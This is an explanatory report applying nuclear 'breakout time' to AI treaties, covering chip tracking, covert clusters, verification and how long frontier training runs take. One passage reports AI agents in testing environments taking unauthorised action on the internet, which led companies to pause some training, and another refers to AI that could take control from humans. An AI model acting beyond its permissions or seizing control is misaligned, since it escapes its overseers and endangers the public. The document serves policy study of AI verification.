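# Training time as part of the warning after a secret AI cluster is assembled

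## Chip limits, secret clusters and the idea of breakout time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from deciding to break an agreement to the outcome the agreement exists to prevent. The United States and its partners used the idea in negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where the outcome to prevent was a stock of uranium large and pure enough for a bomb. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. They have proposed agreements under which states would halt or cap the training of the most capable AI systems, usually enforced by supervising the specialised chips that do the training. A state could cheat by keeping some of those chips back and assembling them into a covert cluster. It would still have to train a dangerous model, meaning one with the abilities the agreement exists to rule out, and training at the frontier has taken months.

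### Why agreements target chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, possibly for decades. Other proposals are less restrictive. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyses a bargain in which both countries keep developing frontier AI but declare every large training run in advance and submit it to monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

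The stricter proposals aim to limit what AI systems can do, but such a limit is hard to write into a treaty because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but settled for limiting the amount of computation as a proxy.

Training also takes data and algorithms, but those are information that a person can copy onto a drive and carry across a border, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its approach on that difference. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also considered accounting for electricity, but they preferred chips because electricity has so many other uses that tracking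 it would intrude on far more of ordinary life.

Chips also come from very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step for AI chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Although China has an emerging supply chain of its own, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

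The usual unit for this counting is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The draft treaty would ban clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find and register every cluster above the limit.

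### How a hidden reserve becomes a cluster

Tracking new chips is easier than accounting for those made before the agreement began. The older chips are already in data centres all over the world, and a state that meant to cheat could leave some of them off its register. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might undermine its own domestic round-up of chips. Smaller leaks are also possible, through theft in transit or the pooling of chips from sites that each stay under the 16-chip threshold.

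Public data put a rough upper limit on the size of such a reserve. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would explain much of this remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is probably a loose upper limit on a hidden cluster, because a chip with no known owner in a public database is most likely in an ordinary server room. Scher and colleagues also thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist.

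To turn chips into a cluster, the violator also needs a building, power, cooling and fast connections between the chips, plus people who can keep thousands of machines working together. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The chips don't have to share a building. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic planning case, that developers can spread one training run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.

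### What a training run does

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the model produces noise. A training run is the computation that gives them useful values. The chips process a batch of examples, compare the model's output with the right answer (for a language model, the next fragment of text), calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this with further batches until the run ends.

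Developers train models in two stages. Pre-training comes first and uses enormous general datasets to give the model a broad command of language, code and much else, but leaves it poor at following instructions. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The draft treaty divides the stages slightly differently. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and subjects it to a lower limit, because the weights of many capable models are already public and no treaty can recall them.

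During a training run, developers regularly save a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint. If a machine fails or someone switches off the power, training can resume from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. It can also resume on different chips, provided the checkpoint survives.

Training compute measures the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP and would ban runs above 10^24. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a utilisation of 50 percent, meaning that half of the cluster's theoretical speed goes into useful training. An unregistered set of 16 chips is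 therefore not much of a threat to the ban, but a covert cluster of 10,000 chips, each working at the same rate, would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

Crossing that line would break the treaty without necessarily producing anything dangerous. As of mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of four proposals with numerical limits, the hard caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The same 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Whether training time gives a useful warning therefore depends heavily on the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, which is disputed.

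### Breakout time in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, dealt mainly with uranium enrichment. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power-reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. The time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb depends on its centrifuge capacity, how much gas it starts with, and how far it has already enriched that gas.

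The deal allowed Iran to keep 6,104 centrifuges of its basic type and use 5,060 of them for enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. It also limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium gas to 300 kilograms. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* relays official estimates that Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough material for a bomb before the deal, and one year under it. The restrictions would have kept that time at a year or more for at least ten years.

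The choice of a year was based more on political considerations than technical ones. An April 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, as saying that the aim was to allow enough time "to generate an international response" to an Iranian move towards a weapon. A State Department official told the same researchers that the figure had helped to quantify US negotiating goals and also helped in "selling it politically".

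The figure had two gaps as a measure of how close Iran was to a weapon. The first was that it covered only the time needed to produce the material. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran would still have had to turn the gas into a metal core, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile, which would have taken several months or longer. US intelligence agencies estimated that the remaining work on a nuclear device would take about a year. But they assumed that Iran could do this work while the centrifuges were running, so their estimate for a finished device was also about one year.

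The other gap was that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, which inspectors monitored. US officials thought Iran was more likely to use a secret site, an approach that arms-control specialists call "sneak-out". Sneak-out is the central worry for AI agreements, and a breakout estimate that covered only registered chips would miss it.

President Trump ended US participation in the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. By May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough material for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service describes the agreement as effectively no longer in force in its October 2026 update of the briefing.

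### Two finishing lines for AI

Several authors have already applied the idea to AI policy. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" to mean an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. They concede that breakout could be uncomfortably quick under their plan, which leaves existing chips in use under supervision. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI systems that now run on those chips.

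*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explicitly models its proposal on the Iran deal and sets a target breakout time of two to three years. AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, so the target includes a margin for error to make it possible to be confident that institutions would have at least one year to react. Breakout is complete when AI can either improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack.

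Gan treats the time available to respond to cheating as what decides whether an agreement can survive. In an example with assumed values, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it starts cheating when the pause begins. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because its computing capacity has kept growing. The agreement stops being sustainable in the nineteenth month of the pause, when the time needed to reach the frontier drops below 6.89 months.

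The main verification studies focus on detection. Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all ask how one state could check what another is doing with its chips. Baker and colleagues treat verifying the absence of hidden data centres as a separate task. They define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, so time is part of the activity they want to detect. How long a violator would need to train a model once its hidden chips were running is a separate question, as is what others could do in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open.

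Breakout time for AI could be measured up to the point when a covert cluster is installed, connected and ready to train, or up to the point when the dangerous model has been trained. The cluster corresponds roughly to the uranium in the Iranian case, and the model to the bomb. Only the second measure includes training time, which covers at least one training run. Training time may also lengthen the warning window, the part of breakout time left after the first detectable sign, in which other states can confirm the breach and act. How much it adds depends on how long training takes, how far a determined violator can shorten it, and how early anyone notices.

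## Why the finishing line matters: a working cluster or a trained model

The time between having a working cluster and having a trained model depends partly on how much of the remaining work a violator could have done before the cluster was ready.

### The stages of a breakout

A covert project has roughly six stages. The violator gathers chips, then assembles the cluster and tests it until thousands of chips can work on one job without constant failures. Next come preparatory experiments, which are small training runs to find out which data, model design and settings are worth using at full scale. The last three stages are pre-training, post-training and using the model. Some stages can overlap.

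| Stage | What it has to wait for | What can go on alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips | Nothing | Preparing the site, experiments |
| Assembly and testing | A first batch of chips and a site with power | Further gathering, experiments |
| Preparatory experiments | A small number of chips | Gathering and assembly |
| Pre-training | A working cluster and a settled design | Writing the tasks for post-training |
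| Post-training | A pre-trained model or a good checkpoint | Early use of intermediate versions |
| Use | A capable enough model | Training the next model |

Adding up the six durations can therefore overstate the total. If the experiments run on other chips while the cluster is being built, breakout time is the longer of those two stages plus the time for pre-training and post-training. Suppose, for illustration, that the cluster takes nine months, the experiments four, pre-training four and post-training two. The project then takes 15 months, although the durations add up to 19. If the violator has no other chips to experiment on, it needs the full 19. Counting only the time to a working cluster would give nine months in both cases.

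Experiments are the easiest stage to finish early, because they need few chips and a state may have done much of the work before signing any agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, so it would prohibit some experiments of any size. But a few dozen chips in a laboratory are much harder to find than a data centre, so a cautious estimate should assume the experiments are over by the time the cluster works.

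Assembly and pre-training can also overlap. A violator could start the run on the first few thousand chips and later resume it from a checkpoint on a larger cluster. That would save some calendar time, though probably not much if most of the chips arrived late.

### The case for counting to the trained model

If other states cut the power to a covert cluster halfway through pre-training, the violator is left with a checkpoint but no finished system. It then has to find another cluster and complete the second half of the run.

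If the other states act a week after post-training ends, the finished weights are already a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Destroying the cluster would not destroy a copy that had left the building the day before, and the other states would have no reliable way of knowing how many copies there were.

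The main reason to count warning time up to the trained model is that intervention could still work during the months of training after the cluster is switched on. Ending the count at the working cluster could also encourage rash decisions. In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020), Davenport and Masterson warn that focusing on the production of bomb material gives the impression that a state must be stopped before it has enough, which can then be used to justify a military strike. A government that believed it would be too late to act once a secret data centre was running would have a similar motive to attack before confirming its suspicions.

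One objection is that an unfinished model may already be dangerous. Abilities build up during a training run, and a violator can take a checkpoint, give it a short round of post-training and use the result. Harm can also occur before training ends. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

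The finishing line should be the first dangerous checkpoint instead of the planned end of the run. If a five-month run at constant speed produces a dangerous model after 60 percent of its compute, only the first three months count as warning time. Inspectors would also have to catch the run earlier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors look for saved copies of weights on a sample of chips. A run that has only just passed the compute limit is very hard to catch because inspectors would need to find a copy saved in the short time since it crossed, so Shavit offers a guarantee only for runs that reach twice the limit. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors would set their own trigger at a fraction of it and keep sampling throughout the run. That takes many more samples and is probably feasible only for the largest runs. Counting only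 the time before the first dangerous checkpoint therefore shortens the useful part of training time, and could remove nearly all of it if the violator started from a model that was already close to dangerous.

Another objection, which has some merit, is that assembly produces the clearest signs, so a state that misses it will probably miss the training too. Cooling equipment is the main feature distinguishing a data centre from other buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. The cluster also needs unusually fast connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says the treaty's drafters set the threshold at 25 gigabits per second because AI hardware uses faster links than that, while almost no home or facility other than a data centre has an internet connection that fast. Once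 the equipment is in place, a training run may add few new signs, since the building looks the same from one month to the next.

Assembly determines when the warning starts, but its length also depends on the choice of finishing line. Under the durations assumed above, if satellite images revealed the site three months before completion, there would be three months of warning before the cluster was working and at least nine before the model was trained. If nobody spotted the site before completion, training would be the only time left for an informant to come forward or an inspector to follow up a discrepancy in the chip records.

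A violator may also have assembled its cluster before an agreement took effect and before anyone was looking. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks all new chips, the search for hidden capacity matters only at the start, because no more chips can leak out afterwards. Outsiders already miss a great deal of ordinary construction. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres, which concentrates on large and visible sites, covers facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

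The last objection is that the violator can use the model immediately and on a large scale, because the cluster that trained it can also run it. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active, needs about two trillion operations to produce one fragment of text. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^19 operations per second. If a tenth of those were useful, the cluster could produce roughly 500,000 fragments per second, enough for 10,000 copies of the model writing 50 fragments a second each.

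This is a good reason not to add a long "deployment" stage to the end of the estimate. The estimate should still include training time, since there is nothing dangerous to copy until training has produced it. The copies would also compete for chips with the violator's next training run. In Gan's model, serving users, capabilities research and safety research all draw on the same computing capacity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which a company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development when nothing restrains it, but only 20 percent under their proposed limits, with 51 percent going to customers. A covert project would face a similar choice between using the model it had and training a better one.

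### Where nuclear estimates stop the clock

Nuclear analysts have argued for years about where the finishing line should be. The Iran deal's estimate stopped at enough material for one weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* describes this as the usual convention. Analysts generally define "enough" as the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. This is the approximate amount of material from which nobody can rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

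One practical reason to stop at the material is that enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can visit, while the later work is easier to hide and its progress is harder to measure. *Steps to Weaponization*, from the US think tank FDD, points out that initial assembly needs only small, nondescript buildings. It adds that Iran might move its weapons-grade uranium out of monitored storage only about two months before the devices were finished. In that case, the violator would do the easily hidden work first and leave the step most likely to trigger an alarm until late.

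But an estimate that only covers the time needed to get enough material for a bomb can reach zero before a bomb exists. This happened in June 2022, when Albright and Burkhard (2022) judged in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* that Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to be sure it could make a nuclear explosive. After that, the estimate could not fall further, even if Iran moved closer to a weapon.

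Estimates that include building the weapon vary widely. American officials had estimated that building the weapon would take about a year. Davenport and Masterson describe a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran would need six months for the material but about two years for a bomb.

By 2025, US and Israeli intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how quickly Iran could build a nuclear weapon. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the US think tank CSIS, gives the American estimate as one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Both agreed that Iran could produce the uranium quickly. Most of the gap arose because the American estimate was for a deliverable weapon and Mossad's was for a crude device.

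AI estimates can disagree in the same way. In Gan's model, a country that cheats during a pause succeeds when it passes the level at which its rival has stopped. But in the main calibration, a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The same secret programme would fail if that were the finishing line. Naming "the trained model" as the finishing line is therefore not enough unless the parties also agree which model they mean.

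The IAEA's rules come closer to covering the whole process. Its safeguards glossary defines "conversion time" as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of an explosive device. The estimates depend on the material's starting form.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Their oxides and other pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures, scrap | 1–3 weeks |
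| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, thorium | 3–12 months |

For these figures, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes (perhaps on dummy components), and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. But conversion time excludes transport to the conversion plant, final assembly of the device and everything after that. It therefore ends later than the usual breakout estimate, which stops at uranium gas, but before the weapon is complete.

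An AI agreement could use the same method. From bottom to top, the rows of its table would be loose chips, a tested cluster, a cluster with a half-trained model, and a pre-trained model that lacked only post-training. Each row would assume that the violator had finished its experiments and prepared its data, because inspectors could hardly prove otherwise. With the durations assumed earlier, the entry for a tested cluster would be six months.

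Conversion time also determines how quickly inspectors need to notice that material is missing. An earlier edition of the IAEA glossary defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes a rule that detection time should roughly equal conversion time, though it can be longer where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Copying that rule for AI would be a mistake, because inspectors could discover a six-month training run at the end of the sixth month, with no time left to respond.

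US law requires more. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials who decide whether to let another country reprocess or transfer nuclear fuel must give foremost consideration to "timely warning". The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says this means the United States should learn of a diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the country could turn the material into an explosive device. The standard therefore measures warning up to the point when a device could be ready, and it leaves time to act before then. But it proved hard to maintain. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes its history from 1978 to 1996 as one of systematic dismantling, while the government gave trading partners long-term consent to reprocess fuel.

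The comparison with nuclear material has limits. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticise writers on AI for conflating two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check that a civilian programme stays civilian, and their core purpose is to detect diverted material in time. Arms control treaties let states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, and each treaty has its own methods. Conversion time is a concept from the safeguards system. A pact between the United States and China to restrain AI would be closer to an arms control treaty, and neither country would necessarily accept an outside agency's timetable for inspecting its data centres.

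Each bomb needs its own batch of uranium, so an estimate for one weapon understates the time needed to build an arsenal. Davenport and Masterson think it highly improbable that Iran would break out for a single untested device. Once a violator has trained a model, however, it can make as many copies as it has chips to run. There is also no agreed amount of compute equivalent to the "significant quantity" of nuclear material.

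One difference between nuclear and AI programmes supports counting warning time until the model is trained. A would-be nuclear power can do its large, visible work at the enrichment plant and then move to small workshops. An AI developer has to keep the large cluster running throughout pre-training, so its most conspicuous asset remains exposed to interruption for months after it first works. Post-training may need fewer chips, in which case the final stage would be more like that of a nuclear programme.

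### A limit measured in time

The LessWrong proposal of September 2026 makes the finishing line part of the rule. Most proposed agreements limit something that exists at a given moment, such as the abilities of the best permitted model, the number of chips one party may hold or the compute in one run. This proposal would instead limit how close anyone may come to gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that could take control from humans on its own or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. It would permit AI only up to a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least a set amount of time to reach those abilities.

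The target of two to three years is a minimum, meant to guarantee at least one year. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. A pause would be tolerable if its breakout time were estimated at three years and turned out to be one, but not if it were estimated at one year and turned out to be four months.

In both examples, an estimate is wrong by a factor of three. The same error would cut the two years at the lower end of the target to eight months, which is less than the minimum the margin is meant to protect. If errors of that size are realistic, the target should be three years rather than two.

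The case for a wide margin depends on the claim that AI progress speeds up as models approach dangerous abilities. Existing models help researchers build better ones, so getting from 80 to 100 percent of the way to those abilities should take less time than getting from 60 to 80 percent. A model at 80 percent might be harmless itself but still leave too little time to catch a violator who started from it.

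Progress also accelerates in Gan's model. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in about three months. Part of the acceleration comes from growing computing capacity and part from better models, which make research ten times as productive by the end. A covert cluster might not grow, however, and with capacity held constant, Gan's equation implies that the step from 80 to 100 percent would take about 63 percent as long as the step before it. That would be a serious loss of warning time, though a smaller one than the 18-month path suggests. Gan assumes the tenfold gain, so the model's agreement with the LessWrong argument is not independent evidence for that argument.

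The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each pound takes as much work to enrich as the one before. That is true of the quantity but misleading about the time, because enriching uranium to 20 percent already takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, as Davenport and Masterson note. A country with a stock of 20 percent uranium is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the percentage. The negotiators of the Iran deal dealt with this short last stretch by keeping enrichment far below 20 percent.

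The threshold could move under the proposal. Suppose, for example, that the best permitted system is Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes algorithms 20 percent more efficient. The authority should then strongly consider lowering the permitted level to Model 7 and ordering the deletion of Model 8. If somebody instead published the weights of a model above the threshold, the authority would reduce the number of chips that any one party could hold. Chips and models are thus partly interchangeable, so a pause that allowed a stronger model and N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and 2N chips.

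Gan's results support revising the limits. In the main example, a follower that begins to cheat 12 months into a pause catches up after 8.61 months. Inspectors who found the programme after 10 months would have met a one-year detection standard that was adequate when the pause began, but the follower would already have caught up.

The hardest part of the proposal is its starting point. Its author believed in September 2026 that full self-improvement was one or two years away at the current rate of progress. If so, the world was already inside its two-to-three-year limit, and an agreement would have to remove some existing capability or many existing chips before it could freeze anything.

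Somebody would also have to produce the estimate, and the parties would have strong reasons to dispute it. Even for Iran, whose enrichment plants inspectors knew well, estimates of breakout time in June 2020 ranged from three to six months, partly because nobody was sure how well the newer centrifuges worked. Estimating the time to a dangerous AI model requires predicting what future training will produce, and the difficulty of doing so led Scher and colleagues to propose limiting compute instead.

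The two approaches can work together, as they did in the Iran deal. Negotiators chose limits on equipment and stockpiles to meet the one-year target, and inspectors checked compliance with those limits instead of trying to measure the time directly. An AI agreement could likewise use a three-year target to decide how many chips a party may hold and how much compute a training run may use. Negotiators would need to know how long a run takes on a given number of chips to set those limits.

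## How long a frontier training run takes, and why

The length of a training run is the amount of computation in it divided by the rate at which the cluster gets through the work:

duration = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

With compute in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second, the answer comes out in seconds, of which there are 86,400 in a day.

Training compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual approximation for language models is six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their weights on any one fragment, so only those active weights count in the calculation.

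### Two real runs

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the number of chips it used, 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which for 405 billion weights means about 15.6 trillion fragments of text. At 10^15 operations per second each, or 1.64 × 10^19 combined, the chips would in theory have finished in 27 days. According to Epoch, the run took 89 days, so average utilisation over the whole period was about 30 percent. At 40 percent, the run would have taken 67 days.

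Utilisation falls short of 100 percent for two main reasons. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and failures sometimes slow or stop the whole job. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) separates the two for a model called MAI-Base-1, which the company trained on about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The run achieved 90 percent of its ideal pace, with 51 hours of overhead. If those 51 hours account for the missing 10 percent, the run took 510 hours, or just over 21 days, which matches the figure in Lockwood's notes on the model. The cluster spent 14 hours not training and 6.5 hours repeating steps after falling back to a checkpoint, and it lost another 18 hours to running slower than it should have.

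Breakdowns therefore caused little of the loss, and most of it came from the chips' ordinary running. MAI-Base-1 has 35 billion active weights and saw 30 trillion fragments in its main run, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A GB200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was about 19 percent over the 510 hours, or 21 percent without the overhead. Lockwood cites 20 percent for an earlier Microsoft run. One likely reason for the low figure, which NVIDIA explains in an account of its own record, is that a mixture of experts does less arithmetic per fragment, so communication between chips increasingly limits the speed. NVIDIA trained a model of this type at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each of its GB300 chips, more than an H100's theoretical maximum on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA was showcasing its own hardware, so a covert project should expect to do worse.

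### A 165-day example

Suppose a violator runs a covert cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilisation and wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster does 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so the run takes 14.3 million seconds, or about 165 days.

The compute in this example is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch's overview of its findings still described it as the largest known training run. This amount of compute is not a known danger threshold. The public has been using Grok 4 since its release, so that much compute, used with 2025 methods, evidently did not produce a catastrophe. With better methods, the same amount might be enough for a dangerous model.

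The 165 days is how long Grok 4's training would take on 100,000 H100-equivalents, not an estimate of how long it actually took. xAI used a cluster of about 200,000 chips, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). The example uses half as many because 100,000 H100-equivalents is the top of the range of hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten were unwilling to rule out. Electricity use offers a rough check on the result. A site of that size draws about 100 megawatts, or roughly 400 gigawatt-hours over 165 days, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours.

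The run takes 231 days at 25 percent utilisation and 116 days at 50 percent. Lower precision shortens it further. On the draft treaty's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, the same chips would finish in 58 days. Anyone who quotes a training time should therefore say which number format they assumed.

Compute is often the least certain input to an estimate of training time, because developers rarely publish it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and labels its central figure speculative. On a given cluster, that fourfold range in compute produces a fourfold range in estimated training time.

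Larger runs than Grok 4's have probably taken place by now. According to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued from Grok 4's release, the largest run by the end of 2026 would be about ten times as big. But training compute doesn't rise with every new model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5.

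The most useful recent clue is a remark by Musk, relayed on a personal blog by alby13 (2026), that pre-training a model with 10 trillion weights takes about two months at his Colossus 2 data centre. Epoch's November estimate of the site's capacity is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Using all of them to train one model for 60 days at 35 percent utilisation would give a total of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a little over five times the figure for Grok 4. The true total is presumably lower, because the site was training seven models at once.

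### How long runs have been in practice

Epoch AI collected training times for 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. It fitted a trend to the logarithm of training time and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Emberson (2024), *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, describes a broader set of notable models going back to 2010, in which training time grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 a year.

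Some individual runs are more informative than the trend. The table below gives their lengths and compute, which come from Epoch's data, except for MAI-Base-1, where they follow from Microsoft's figures.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
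| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | February 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |
| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 21 |

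Falcon-180B took 180 days to train and ByteDance's model took 21, though they needed almost the same amount of compute. A developer largely chooses how long a training run takes when deciding how many chips to use.

The six models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's table each took between 89 and 104 days to train, even though the largest used about 30 times as much compute as the smallest. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its training took five fewer days. Leading developers seem to have settled on about three months and then assembled enough chips to finish in that time. If so, most of the growth in training time in Epoch's trend comes from the years before GPT-4.

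The few run lengths that companies have disclosed since then don't show a return to growth. Microsoft's run took three weeks, though it used far less compute than frontier runs. Musk's figure of two months is for a much larger model and covers only pre-training. These two figures are weak evidence against a trend fitted to 38 models, but they do count against extrapolating it to nine-month runs.

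Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs. Epoch's own growth rates suggest a smaller share, since a 1.4-fold increase in run length accounts for closer to a fifth of a 4.8-fold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale.

### The economic ceiling

A developer with a modest cluster could in principle train a model on it for five years. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this would rarely make sense, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake the developer.

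Their argument starts with a developer who has a fixed sum of money and a deadline, T, and has to decide when to buy chips and begin. Call the starting time S. If the performance that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, then chips bought at time S deliver an amount proportional to e^(gS) each year. They run for T − S years, so the total compute per dollar is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

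Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g. For example, delaying the start of a ten-month run by a month cuts its running time by about a tenth, which is worthwhile only if chips improve by more than about a tenth in that month.

Better methods and bigger budgets give further reasons to wait. Since their effects multiply, the growth rates add:

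longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of methods + growth rate of spending)

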